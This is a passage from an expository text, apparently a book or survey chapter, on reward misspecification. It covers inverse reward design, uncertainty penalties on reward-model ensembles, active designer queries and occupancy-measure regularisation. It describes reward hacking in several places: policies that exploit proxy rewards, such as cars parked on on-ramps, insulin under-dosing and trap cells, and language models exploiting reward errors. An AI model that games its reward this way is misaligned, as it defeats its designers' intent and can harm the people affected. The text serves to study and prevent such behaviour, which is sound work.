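The training feature counts did best in the preliminary comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to their training and test maps being similar enough that the robot could usually still find a familiar kind of path. They expect the best choice to depend on the situation.

Learned reward models have a similar problem. When people only say which of two answers is better, their judgements determine the difference between the two scores but not the scores themselves. One model might score two answers 5 and 3, and another −5 and −7. Both score the first answer 2 points higher, but their scores for each answer differ by 10, which looks like great uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) warns that such arbitrary constants can inflate uncertainty estimates, and adds regularisation terms when training its models.

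### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested worst-case planning in Lavaland, a gridworld in which the robot moves in four directions. They generated maps in which neighbouring cells tended to be alike. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They compared a literal robot, which optimised the proxy reward as written, with robots that used inverse reward design and planned for the worst case. They tested inverse reward design with both approximations to the normalising constant from the previous section, and measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava.

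In the side-effect condition, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, including lava. The robots that planned for the worst case touched lava less often than the literal robot.

In another condition, the robot had two sensors, each with its own features for grass, dirt and target. The sensors always agreed in training, but on the test maps one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. Suppose the target is worth +1 and grass −0.2. A lava cell is then worth +1 if all the weight is on the sensor that reads "target", −0.2 if it is all on the other sensor, and 0.4 if it is split equally. A real target is worth +1 in all three cases, so the cautious robot prefers it even if the lava is closer. A literal robot whose proxy relies on the sensor that reads lava as the target heads for whichever is closer. The cautious robots again touched lava less often.

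Both conditions are artificial, because a designer who forgot about lava would not build a lava feature, and in the second condition the robot still receives neat terrain labels. In the harder conditions, the robot received 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a normal distribution that depended on the terrain. The intended values were +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and nobody supplied a value for lava.

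One version of the proxy was a linear regression from the raw observations to these values, fitted to 1,000 samples of the three known terrains. The results resembled those of the simpler conditions, and the cautious robots avoided lava even though they had no feature for it. This may be because the average values of three terrains place roughly three constraints on 50 weights, so many reward functions fit the known terrains but disagree about lava. Some penalise it heavily, and the cautious robots plan for those.

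The other version classified each cell as dirt, grass or target and assigned the values to these labels. All the methods did worse here. The literal robot did worse because it classified every cell separately, so there was a good chance that it would label at least one lava cell "target". If it mislabels 1 lava cell in 20 this way, for instance, a map with 20 lava cells has a 64% chance of containing at least one false target, and the robot will head for it to collect the reward.

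Inference was also harder because Alice's proxy now depended on the labels, which are a non-linear function of the 50 numbers, while the robot's candidate rewards were linear in those numbers. The robot had to find a linear reward that reproduced the proxy's behaviour and also work out how uncertain that reward was. Finding a matching reward was much easier with the regression proxy because that proxy was linear.

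These results support caution as a way to avoid lava, but they don't measure what the robot gives up by being cautious. A robot that never moved would get a perfect score, and the test maps contained no new terrain that was harmless or useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also chose their planning method in a preliminary comparison that used the side-effect and two-sensor features, so the results in those conditions may make it look somewhat better than it is.

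*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much robots that infer rewards from demonstrations lose by planning cautiously. In 100 random 8 × 8 gridworlds, the robot saw five demonstrations of five steps each, which covered at most 25 of the 64 states. One policy maximised the average return over the whole posterior, and the other maximised the average over its worst 10%, a milder form of worst-case planning known as conditional value at risk.

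Returns are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 100 under the true reward. Caution made little difference when the robot could sample the posterior accurately (75.8 with caution and 75.4 without). With the faster approximation that Bajgar and colleagues propose, caution lowered the true return from 70.8 to 66.9. It raised the return in the worst 10% of cases only from 49.0 to 49.7, well within the margin of error. The policy that was optimal under the true reward scored −4.1 in those worst cases because it crossed states that the demonstrations had left uncertain, so a cautious planner would have rejected it. However, the rewards of the states in these gridworlds all came from a single normal distribution, so there was no rare disaster like lava for caution to prevent.

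### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

Many newer systems train several reward models, called an ensemble, and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. A common rule lowers the reward where the models disagree:

penalised reward = μ − λσ²

Here μ is the average of the models' rewards, σ² is their variance, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) analyses this rule for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the agent is a language model and its reward comes from a model of human judgements.

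If three reward models give lava the weights −10, 0 and +10, then the mean μ is 0 and the variance σ² is 66.7. Rob takes the detour once the penalised weight falls below −4, which happens when λ exceeds 0.06. If λ is 1, the penalised weight is −66.7, although the lowest weight in any of the three models is −10.

Hahami and colleagues explain this excess by deriving the rule as an approximation to another formula:

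cautious reward = −b log(average of exp(−r/b))

They imagine an adversary who shifts probability towards the models with low rewards but pays a price for each shift, set by the positive number b. If b is very large, the adversary can afford almost no change, and the result is the average reward. As b approaches 0, the result approaches the lowest reward in the ensemble. The subtracted penalty, with λ = 1/(2b), matches this formula exactly when the rewards follow a normal distribution. For the three lava weights, the two diverge as b shrinks:

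| b | Cautious weight, full formula | Mean minus penalty | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.3 | −0.3 | B |
| 5 | −5.2 | −6.7 | A |
| 1 | −8.9 | −33.3 | A |

Their work is theoretical, with no experiments. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tested penalties for uncertainty at several strengths on a simulated legged robot, but the uncertainty was about how the robot moves, not its reward. Without a penalty, the robot's policy earned more reward in the learned simulation but visited more uncertain states. A stronger penalty reduced both the uncertainty and the reward in the learned simulation, and it narrowed the gap between performance there and in the reference simulator.

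Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, argues against subtraction because it can drive rewards below zero and destabilise learning. Singha's method divides the estimated value instead:

score = μ / (1 + λ(a σ_m + b σ_h))

Here μ is the average of five value estimates, σ_m is their standard deviation, and σ_h is the standard deviation of the rewards given by three simulated human annotators. The numbers a and b weight the two kinds of disagreement.

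Division creates its own reference-point problem because it pulls every value towards 0. This lowers the scores of uncertain options with positive values, as intended, but raises the scores of those with negative values. In the lava example, route B has an average return of −4 and a standard deviation of 8.2. With Singha's settings (λ = 2, a = 0.5) and no disagreement between annotators, its score rises to −0.4. Route A stays at −8, so the uncertainty makes the lava more attractive. Singha's proof that uncertainty lowers the score covers only positive values.

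Singha tested the method in gridworlds with a goal worth +10 and trap cells that gave the agent +4 but were bad under the true reward. On a 6 × 6 grid, the method cut trap visits from about 16 to about 0. An agent that measured both kinds of disagreement but did not use them to discount its values still made 13.5 trap visits, so the improvement came from acting on the uncertainty.

These results are weaker evidence than they appear. The annotators disagreed about the traps because Singha programmed them to, and the agent encountered the traps during training, so they were not unseen states. The preprint also gives two different counts of trap visits in the last 100 episodes on the 10 × 10 grid, 10 in one place and 274 in another. It is also unclear whether the cautious agent still reached the goal. On the 6 × 6 grid, its observed return of 9.1 fits a direct walk to the goal, but its true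 return of −4.0 is what it would get from taking 40 steps at −0.1 each without reaching the goal.

### When every model makes the same mistake

A penalty based on disagreement fails if all the models are wrong in the same way. Suppose five reward models are trained on the same lava-free maps and all score lava as if it were the target, with weights of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1. The variance is 0.004, so with λ = 1 the penalty is negligible and route B appears to return −3. If the true weight is −10, the route actually returns −14.

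Singha's experiment contained a mild case of this. When the agent used only the disagreement between value estimates, it still made about 4 trap visits, which Singha attributes partly to "spurious agreement" in the ensemble. Adding the annotators' disagreement reduced the visits to about 0, but this worked because the simulated annotators did not share the ensemble's mistake.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out the general case for language models that judge other models' answers. They split each judge's error into a part c that all judges share and a part u of its own. If there are J judges and these parts are independent, then

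variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

average disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

Averaging over more judges reduces the effect of their individual errors, but an error they all share stays in the average and does not show up as disagreement between them. If the errors of ten judges have an average correlation of 0.5, averaging them reduces the error only as much as averaging 1.8 independent judges would.

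Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can reveal the shared error. Five models could all give lava a weight near +1 because lava is worth +1, or because it is worth −10 and every model is 11 too high. To tell these cases apart, Rob needs information from outside the ensemble, such as Alice's own judgement of lava. If that signal is noisy, its noise looks like an error shared by the models, so Afrin and Shihab propose using two independent signals.

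Inverse reward design handles this case better if the prior over lava weights is wide, because Rob then stays uncertain about the reward for lava. An ensemble of neural networks is not guaranteed to stay uncertain in a new state, because the spread of its predictions depends on how differently the networks extrapolate.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that training a reasoning model more conservatively on fixed data, so that it stays closer to a reference model, can make it exploit reward errors more when training later continues on new outputs.

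### Lava and gold look alike

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a cautious robot also avoids good surprises, "like a giant pot of gold". A variance penalty can be worse than worst-case planning in this respect, because it penalises uncertainty even when no possibility is bad. Suppose Rob's candidate weights for a new terrain are 0, +10 and +20. Worst-case planning uses a weight of 0, and Rob takes the short route. The average is +10 and the variance is again 66.7, so with λ = 0.3 the penalised weight is −10 and Rob takes the detour around terrain that is harmless under every candidate.

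A less cautious setting would let Rob collect more gold but would also send it into more lava. As long as Rob has the same beliefs about gold and lava, no planning rule can make it cross the gold and avoid the lava. It needs new information, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer questions will be key to getting it.

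## The flight-shopping agent: asking the designer

Alice also wants an agent to buy her plane tickets. She prefers cheap flights, but she would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid a red-eye (a flight with an overnight leg). In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) describe how she writes the agent's reward function. She starts with a weight of −1 per dollar, and the agent buys a $6 flight with a stop. She would have preferred the $7 nonstop flight, so she adds a weight of −5 per stop. The agent now buys the $7 flight, and Alice considers the job done, not noticing that her reward ignores red-eyes. Next time, the agent buys a cheap red-eye when she would have paid more for a daytime flight.

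The lava robot's training map contained no lava. Alice's training flights can include red-eyes and still leave her opinion of them open. These three flights, for example, fit the story:

| Flight | Stops | Red-eye | Value to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 1 | yes | −14 |
| $7 | 0 | yes | −10 |
| $8 | 1 | no | −13 |

The $7 flight beats the $6 flight whatever Alice thinks of red-eyes, because both are red-eyes. It also beats the $8 flight unless she would pay more than $6 to avoid a red-eye. Red-eye penalties of $0, $3 and $5 are therefore training-equivalent. Alice's final reward shows only which flight is best, so inverse reward design can rule out a penalty well above $6 but can't distinguish between the smaller ones. Mindermann and colleagues remark that a person would also struggle if they knew only that Alice dislikes stops.

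### Choosing between bad rewards

In active inverse reward design, Alice answers a series of queries instead of writing a reward once. Each query is a small set of candidate rewards, and she picks the one that leads to the behaviour she likes best in the training environment. None of the candidates has to be good. Suppose one depends only on the price and another only on whether the flight is a red-eye. An agent optimising the first buys the $6 flight, and an agent optimising the second buys the $8 flight. Alice wants neither, but she prefers the $8 flight. Both flights have one stop, so her answer shows that avoiding a red-eye is worth more than $2 to her. The agent can now infer that she would prefer an $8 daytime flight to an otherwise identical $6 red-eye.

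After each answer, the agent updates its beliefs with the same designer model as the lava robot. Suppose it considers red-eye penalties of $0 and $3 equally likely, β is 1, and Alice could have written three rewards, one that buys each flight. When she writes the one that buys the $7 flight, the probability of the $3 penalty only falls from 50% to 49%. When she then prefers the $8 flight to the $6 flight, it rises to 85%. Updating on her answer also takes less computation than updating on the reward she wrote, because the normalising constant Z(w) only has to cover the rewards in the query and not every reward she could have written.

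If Alice never makes mistakes, asking her for the best of 10 rewards has 10 possible outcomes. If she compares them two at a time, she can eventually rank all 10, and there are 10! = 3,628,800 possible rankings, or fewer if some of the rewards lead to the same behaviour. The ranking contains much more information but takes more questions. One comparison provides at most one bit, so finding the right ranking among 3.6 million takes at least 22 comparisons in the worst case.

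### Picking the question

The agent chooses the query whose answer it expects to learn most from:

information gain = H[answer] − average over r of H[answer | r]

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. The first term is the agent's uncertainty about what Alice will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew her true reward r, averaged over its current beliefs about r. This remainder comes from noise in her answers, which gives the agent no information about r.

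If penalties of $0 and $3 are equally likely, asking Alice to choose between the $6 and $8 flights has an information gain of 0.98 − 0.68 = 0.30 bits. If both candidate rewards lead to the same flight, Alice can only guess. The agent is then as uncertain as possible about her answer, and knowing her true reward would not reduce that uncertainty, so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

Searching every possible query would take too long, because a pool of 100 rewards contains about 75 million sets of five. The agent instead builds a query greedily. It starts with one random reward and repeatedly adds the reward that raises the information gain most, which takes about 400 evaluations. In the experiments, this worked as well as a search through 10,000 random queries. A pool of 100 is enough because many reward functions lead to the same behaviour, so the agent can discard most rewards and keep most of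 the behaviours.

Two rewards that differ in many weights can be hard to compare, so Mindermann and colleagues also propose feature queries. The agent picks one or a few weights for Alice to set and fixes the rest at values it chooses. Alice might set a weight by moving a slider and watching how the behaviour changes. A single slider lets her choose among many rewards without reading a list of them.

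### Twenty questions to a simulated designer

In the shopping experiments, the agent chose among 100 flights with 20 random features each. In a navigation task, it moved around a 10 × 10 grid with walls and 20 objects, some to approach and some to avoid. The agent usually considered a million candidate true rewards, asked 20 queries about one training environment, and then planned for the average reward in 100 new environments.

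After about five questions, small queries gave better results than full inverse reward design. For this comparison, Mindermann and colleagues chose the queries at random and reduced the candidates to 10,000, because full inverse reward design requires a plan for every proxy. Larger queries did better on the first question because they quickly identify the best behaviour in training. Small queries became useful once the remaining uncertainty was about suboptimal behaviour. In a separate test, queries chosen for their information gain did substantially better than random ones.

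The agent could also learn a complicated reward from simple questions. The true reward had hundreds of interactions between features, but the agent could only ask about rewards that were linear in the features. It still learned well, because the update depends on the behaviour a candidate reward produces, not on the candidate's form. When the agent wrongly assumed that the true reward was linear too, it became confident and did badly in the new environments.

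A program that knew the true reward gave all the answers, using the same formula, and the same β of 0.5, that the agent used to interpret them. The experiments therefore show how much the agent can learn from a designer who fits its model exactly, but they didn't test whether people can compare two bad flights reliably or whether their mistakes look like the noise in the formula. Larger queries reduced the total regret over the 20 questions, but this result assumes that people choose as well from a long list as from a short one.

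Active inverse reward design would not have kept the robot out of the lava, because its questions are still about behaviour on a map without lava. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest designing new environments that contain the missing feature.

### Showing the designer a new environment

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a system that looks for informative environments during development and asks the designer to write a reward for each one. Designers normally revise a reward when they happen to come across an environment where it fails, which may be after the robot is in use.

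They describe this process as its own MDP, with the design assistant as the agent. The state consists of the environments the designer has considered so far and her true reward, which the assistant can't observe. Each action adds an environment. The designer then writes a new proxy, either for that environment alone or for the whole set, and the assistant updates its beliefs.

The assistant's goal is a high true return in the environments where the robot will work, but it doesn't have access to these during development. It therefore proposes the environment M that it expects to reduce its uncertainty about the reward weights w the most:

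f(M) = H[w | earlier proxies] − expected H[w | earlier proxies and the proxy for M]

This formula tends to give high scores to environments where the current proxy fails, even though it has no term for failure. An environment is informative when plausible rewards recommend different behaviour there, which means the proxy has a good chance of being wrong. For the lava robot, a map with a lava shortcut and a dirt detour would score well if the assistant was unsure about lava. A map of grass and dirt would not score well once Alice's preferences about grass were clear.

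He and Dragan tested the assistant on a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost of three lanes. The road had two other cars and two traffic cones, and the reward was a weighted sum of six features, such as speed and distance from other cars. The assistant could vary the starting positions of the other cars and the cones, which gave 274,000 development environments. For each proposal, it compared 64 of these environments under 500 candidate rewards. Solving the resulting 32,000 planning problems took about four minutes.

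With simulated designers, the environments the assistant proposed led to lower regret than random environments or the most crowded ones. Some informative environments looked easy. In one, the road was nearly empty, but the current reward still made the car crash.

Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' institution then designed rewards over four rounds. Nobody knew the experts' true rewards, so He and Dragan counted how often the car broke any of seven rules, such as not colliding and not leaving the road. The assistant's environments led to the fewest violations. The experts also gave high failure ratings to some environments in which the car broke none of the rules, such as when it narrowly avoided a collision. A search for rule violations would have missed these environments. The result is encouraging, but the sample is small, as the experts wrote only 36 rewards across three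 ways of choosing environments.

The experiment did not include a new kind of state. The deployment roads had the same two cars and two cones as the development roads, with the cars starting in a narrower range of positions. He and Dragan say the method works best if the development set covers everything the robot will meet, and that drastically different environments can still cause unexpected failures.

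The designer can add a feature when she sees from an environment that she needs one. The assistant then reassesses her earlier proxies using the longer list of features. Alice could therefore discover lava in a proposed map and penalise it, if someone had included lava in the map generator.

### Demonstrations in chosen mazes

Writing a reward for every new environment takes expertise. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead ask an expert to demonstrate the task in each environment the learner chooses. The learner also selects environments by a different rule, which uses regret instead of entropy:

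choose the T that maximises: min over π of the average over R of (best return under R in T − return of π under R in T)

Here T is an environment, π is a policy, and the average is over the learner's beliefs about the reward R. The rule selects the environment where even the policy that best compromises between the candidate rewards loses the most.

Suppose Rob again considers lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 equally likely. On the map with an 8-step detour and a 4-step lava route, its best compromise is to cross the lava. This costs it 6 in one case out of three, so the average regret is 2. If the two routes are equally long, either choice costs 10 in one case out of three, and the regret rises to 3.3. Rob should therefore ask the expert to demonstrate on the map with equal routes. If the lava route is 20 steps longer than the dirt route, no candidate makes it worth taking, and the regret is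 0. An entropy rule may spend a question on a reward that would never affect what the robot does, but a regret rule will not. (Researchers also use regret to choose levels for training an agent, as the cheese mazes will show.)

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if this maximum regret reaches zero, a robot that plans with the average of its candidate rewards behaves optimally in every environment in the set. The guarantee does not cover environments outside the set.

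In one experiment, an expert walked to the nearest of three goal squares while avoiding lava. The learner could add obstacles but not move the goals or the lava. After two demonstrations in each of three chosen mazes, the learner had found all three goals and at least most of the lava. When the maze stayed the same, the expert kept walking to the same goal, so the learner could not find the other two. Randomly placed obstacles also failed to reveal all the goals, and they sometimes blocked the expert's path completely, so the demonstration contained no information.

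The researchers then used larger tasks, including simulated bodies that had to move under altered gravity or with altered limbs. Each method received 50 demonstrations. The table gives the average score in test environments where no expert had given a demonstration, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

| Task | One environment | Random environments | Chosen environments |
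|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 52 | 53 | 71 |
| Hopper | 34 | 56 | 52 |
| HalfCheetah | 16 | 40 | 35 |
| Swimmer | 44 | 53 | 69 |

In all four tasks, choosing environments did better than using only one, but it beat random selection in only two. The standard errors are as large as 13 points, so the small losses in the other two may be due to chance. In Hopper and HalfCheetah, the benefit came from seeing several environments, and which ones made little difference.

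### Features that keep arriving

An agent can also store the environments it encounters while it works and ask the designer about them in batches, as in the preprint *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023). The agent selects one query for the whole batch, and the designer answers it separately for each environment. When Liampas tried asking for a single answer per batch, the agent never settled on one reward, because a candidate that was best in one environment could be the worst in another.

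The experiments used 12 × 12 gridworlds and simulated answers. With a single training environment, active inverse reward design came close to optimal behaviour after about 50 updates but never fully identified the true reward. With batches, the agent identified it after 30, 15 or 10 updates, depending on the number and size of the batches. Each update needs its own answer, so although the best result came from a single query, the designer had to answer it in ten environments.

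In another experiment, each new batch introduced features that had been zero in all earlier ones. Liampas reports that the agent reached optimal performance after about 40 updates. This is hard to interpret, because each of the six batches had ten updates, so the agent had finished only four. If the last features arrived in the fifth and sixth batches, as the description suggests, the agent could not yet have learned their weights. The features were also new only in a limited sense, because each already had a place in the agent's list and a range of possible weights.

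While it waits for answers, the agent plans cautiously, much like the lava robot. Early in this experiment, when the agent was very uncertain, caution reduced the variance of its expected return by almost half. This variance was calculated from the agent's own beliefs, so the reduction does not show that fewer things went wrong. In the main experiments, the cautious agent earned much less true reward than an agent that planned for the average, until both had learned what the designer wanted. Liampas calls this problem "blindness to success", in which the agent values certainty so highly that it may stay in safe cells and ignore its goal.

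### Asking real people

Recent work has put such questions to people, using language models to help decide what to ask about. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider a person who teaches a robot arm to carry coffee. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the arm passes a laptop at a different distance each time. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy to attend to it.

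The robot measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations. People tend to keep a feature steady when they are paying attention to it, so the robot compares this variation with the variation in simulations where a policy did or did not optimise that feature. A language model estimates which features are likely to matter for the task. The robot then names the doubtful feature ("I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop") and asks for new demonstrations. In a study with a physical arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after such an explanation than after no guidance or after watching what the robot had learned.

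The method works better for neglected features than for absent ones. On a map without lava, the number of lava cells is zero in every demonstration. Because this number never varies, the test could wrongly indicate that lava received careful attention.

Someone who struggled with a demonstration may struggle again, so Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, let the person choose between two movements instead. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it inferred about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. Its uncertainty is then mostly about the neglected features, so choosing questions by information gain, as usual, leads it to ask about them. In simulation, the robot's movements after five questions scored 13% higher on average than with standard preference learning.

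Twelve people then answered ten questions for each of two coffee-carrying tasks, under four conditions. Both the adjusted beliefs and the explanations improved the learned reward, and each helped more when combined with the other. People also found the questions easier with explanations, but they did not significantly prefer having them. One participant was unsure how much weight to give the named feature compared with the others. The simulations also showed that when people consider only the named feature, their answers don't tell the robot how to balance it against the rest.

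This is better evidence about people than a simulated designer can provide, but it covers only part of the process. The researchers told the participants all four objectives in advance, including the ones the robot had to learn. They also gave the robot the correct list of neglected and irrelevant features, so the study did not test whether it could find them itself. In normal use, a language model estimates which features are irrelevant. If the model wrongly labels a feature irrelevant, the robot gives that feature a weight near zero, as Alice did with lava.

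### What no question reaches

Merker and colleagues showed the movements in simulation because it would be unsafe to let a real arm carry out arbitrary movements. Questions about dangerous states generally also need a picture, a description or a simulator that can represent the state without the robot entering it. Questions can therefore only concern states that a person thinks of, a generator can produce, or the robot has already met.

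A larger generator solves only part of the problem. Even if it can produce maps with lava, the robot's reward may have no feature that distinguishes lava from dirt. Every candidate reward then scores the two the same, so the robot expects to learn no more from a lava map than from the same map with dirt. Selecting maps by information gain therefore gives the robot no reason to show Alice the lava, and she will see it only by chance. A regret rule has the same problem because it also compares only the candidate rewards the robot already has.

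The robot could instead ask for help when it reaches the lava, as some agents do in the CoinRun experiments discussed later, but it would first have to notice that something was unfamiliar.

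## Proxy and learned rewards on states the policy newly reaches

Even within its training environment, a robot can reach states its designer never checked. A lava crossing may have been on the training map all along, but if the robot that gathered the training data almost never used it, a reward fitted to those data is nearly untested there. If the fitted reward favours the crossing, the robot will learn to take it on every trip.

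The map and its rules stay the same throughout. Only the robot's habits change, and the occupancy measure describes them.

### Occupancy measures

The occupancy measure of a policy π gives the share of its time that it spends in each state taking each action. With a discount factor γ, it is

μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) × [P(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γ P(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ² P(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + …]

The factor 1 − γ makes the values add up to 1, so μ_π is a probability distribution over pairs of states and actions. If the return is multiplied by the same factor, it becomes an average over this distribution:

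J(π, R) = sum over all s and a of μ_π(s, a) R(s, a)

In undiscounted episodes of fixed length, μ_π is the share of steps on which the pair occurs, and J is the average reward per step.

Testing a fitted reward on held-out data measures its error under the occupancy measure of the policy that produced the data. Training then produces a policy with a different occupancy measure, so the test gives little information about the reward's error under the new policy.

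### A small average error

In the earlier lava example, route A is an 8-step detour with a return of −8, and route B is a 4-step route through lava with a true return of −14. Each episode lasts 8 steps, so a robot that takes route B spends the last 4 waiting at the target for a reward of 0.

The robot that collected the data made 1,000 trips and took route B once, so 1 of its 8,000 steps was on lava. A reward model fitted to these data gives the correct reward everywhere except on lava, where it gives −1 instead of −11. Its average absolute error over those steps is 10/8,000, or 0.00125, so it would look very accurate if judged by average error.

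Under this model, route B returns −4 and route A returns −8, so a robot that optimises the model always takes route B. One step in 8 is now on lava, and the model's average error is 1.25, a thousand times higher than before. The true return of each trip is 6 lower than it would be on route A.

A short calculation connects error and regret. Let π* be the best policy under the true reward and π̂ the best under the model. The model scores π̂ at least as high as π*, so π̂ can only be worse in truth to the extent that the model misjudges one of them:

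regret of π̂ ≤ (average error on the steps of π*) + (average error on the steps of π̂)

If the average error on the data is ε, and a policy visits no state-action pair more than K times as often as it appears in the data, then the average error on that policy's steps is at most Kε. In the example, K is 1,000 for the new policy and the bound allows a regret of up to 1.25 per step, while the actual regret is 0.75.

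If the data cover every pair, a small enough error therefore guarantees low regret, but how small it must be depends on the rarest pair that a policy could seek out. With a tenth of the error, the model would score lava as −10, route B would appear to return −13, and the robot would take the detour. If the data contain no lava at all, K is infinite and even a perfect fit to the data does not guarantee low regret.

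This can happen even if the model is not biased towards lava, because optimisation favours the shortcuts whose returns the model overestimates. Suppose a map has 100 rarely used shortcuts, all with a true return of −14, and the model's errors on them are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of 3. The best-looking shortcut will appear to return about −6.5, so the robot will prefer it to the detour.

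### A definition based on correlation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses occupancy measures to define reward hacking, in which a policy does well on the proxy reward and badly on the true one. A definition has to exclude proxies that were never reasonable, such as the negative of the true reward. Optimising that proxy lowers the true reward, but nobody would call it hacking. The definition also needs a threshold below which the true reward counts as bad, because a policy can be mediocre without having exploited anything.

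One definition of reward hacking uses a base policy, which represents the behaviour the designer had in mind. A proxy is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r, where r is greater than 0, over the states and actions that the base policy visits. A policy optimised for such a proxy is hacking if its true return is lower than the base policy's.

One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among many human drivers. The true reward is minus the total commuting time, and the proxy is the average speed. When everyone drives normally, faster traffic means shorter commutes, so the two rewards are correlated. But the policy with the highest average speed parks autonomous cars on the on-ramps, so motorway traffic flows freely while the drivers behind the parked cars wait indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever stop on an on-ramp for good, so the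 correlation had never been tested in that situation.

Earlier definitions of a good proxy reward were too strict for such cases. Laidlaw and colleagues cite one under which a proxy is unhackable only if it is a rescaled copy of the true reward, and another that limits how far the proxy and true rewards may differ in any state. Under their own definition, the two rewards can differ by any amount in states the base policy never visits.

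Correlation is a harder test than average error if the base policy ever visits the dangerous state. In the lava example, with the data-collecting robot as the base policy, the model's average error is tiny, but its correlation with the true reward is only 0.20. Almost every step earns −1 under both rewards, so the single step on lava accounts for 96% of the true reward's variance, and the model gets that step wrong.

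What counts as hacking also depends on the choice of base policy. Under this definition, a robot that heavily exploits its proxy is not hacking if it still earns slightly more true reward than a weak base policy.

### A bound on the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the true improvement over the base policy. Let z be the improvement in proxy reward, measured in standard deviations of the proxy reward on the base policy's steps. Then

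improvement in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (z − √(1 − r²) × √χ²)

where the left side is in standard deviations of the true reward. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the new occupancy measure has moved from the old:

χ² = average over the new policy's steps of (μ_new / μ_base − 1)

The proof rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the base policy's steps. The rescaled proxy minus r times the rescaled true reward then has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from one occupancy measure to the other can change the average of any quantity by at most the square root of the product of its variance and χ². Applying this to the difference and rearranging gives the bound.

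This suggests maximising the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where χ² measures how far the policy has moved from the base policy, and λ is √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the proxy reward. Here r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. The higher r is, the further the policy may move from the base policy.

For the lava robot, always taking route B raises the proxy reward by 22.3 standard deviations, which is so large because rewards hardly vary on the base policy's steps. Every step on route B becomes 1,000 times as frequent as under the base policy, so χ² is 999 and the penalty is 0.98 × 31.6, or 31.0. The penalty exceeds the gain, so the robot rejects the plan.

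However, the robot does not switch to taking the detour every time. Route B still earns more proxy reward, so giving up the one lava trip in a thousand would lower the proxy reward and incur a penalty. The robot therefore copies the base policy, including the lava trip. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this can happen even when another policy would improve both rewards, because in some environments the bound is never positive. In those environments, optimising the bound prevents hacking but achieves nothing else.

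The protection also depends on knowing r. If the designer believed the correlation was 0.8, the penalty would be 0.6 × 31.6, or 19.0, and the robot would cross the lava on every trip. Estimating r requires true rewards for a sample of the base policy's steps, and a rare disaster may be missing from the sample. On a map where ordinary rewards varied more, the correlation estimated from a sample without lava would be near 1.

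The bound does not distinguish good states from bad ones when the base policy never visits them. Any policy that enters such a state has infinite divergence from the base policy, so the theorem excludes that policy. The robot therefore avoids both unseen lava and unseen gold, as the cautious robot did when it planned for the worst plausible weight.

### Why penalise states and not only actions

Developers who train language models with RLHF already keep the model close to a base policy, usually the same model before reinforcement learning. But they compare the policies' actions, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much the new policy's probabilities for the next action differ from the base policy's in each situation the new policy reaches.

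Small differences in action can add up to large differences in the states a policy reaches. Suppose the base policy has a 0.1% chance of making a dangerous move at each step, and the new policy has a 2% chance. The two policies behave similarly in every state, but over 100 steps the chance of at least one dangerous move rises from about 10% to 87%.

Laidlaw and colleagues found this pattern in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, where the policy gives insulin and the proxy reward weights the cost of insulin more heavily than the patient's health. One policy gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, but the patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range. The researchers also proved that almost all penalties on action differences fail, in general, to guarantee a lower limit on the true reward.

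The two kinds of penalty coincide for a chatbot that answers a single prompt, because its answer does not affect which prompt comes next and so cannot lead it into new states. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the penalties to diverge once developers optimise language models over long conversations or with tools.

They also replace KL with χ². When the lava robot always takes route B, the KL divergence between its occupancy measure and the base policy's is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. If route B had been ten times rarer in the data, the divergence would be 9.2. The corresponding values of √χ² are 32 and 100, so the χ² penalty grows much faster as the policy moves into states the base policy hardly ever visited.

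Occupancy measures can't be calculated exactly in large environments. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train a classifier to distinguish the new policy's steps from the base policy's, and estimate μ_new / μ_base from its output. During training, the new policy loses reward on steps that the classifier classifies as the new policy's. They call this method Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO).

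### Five environments

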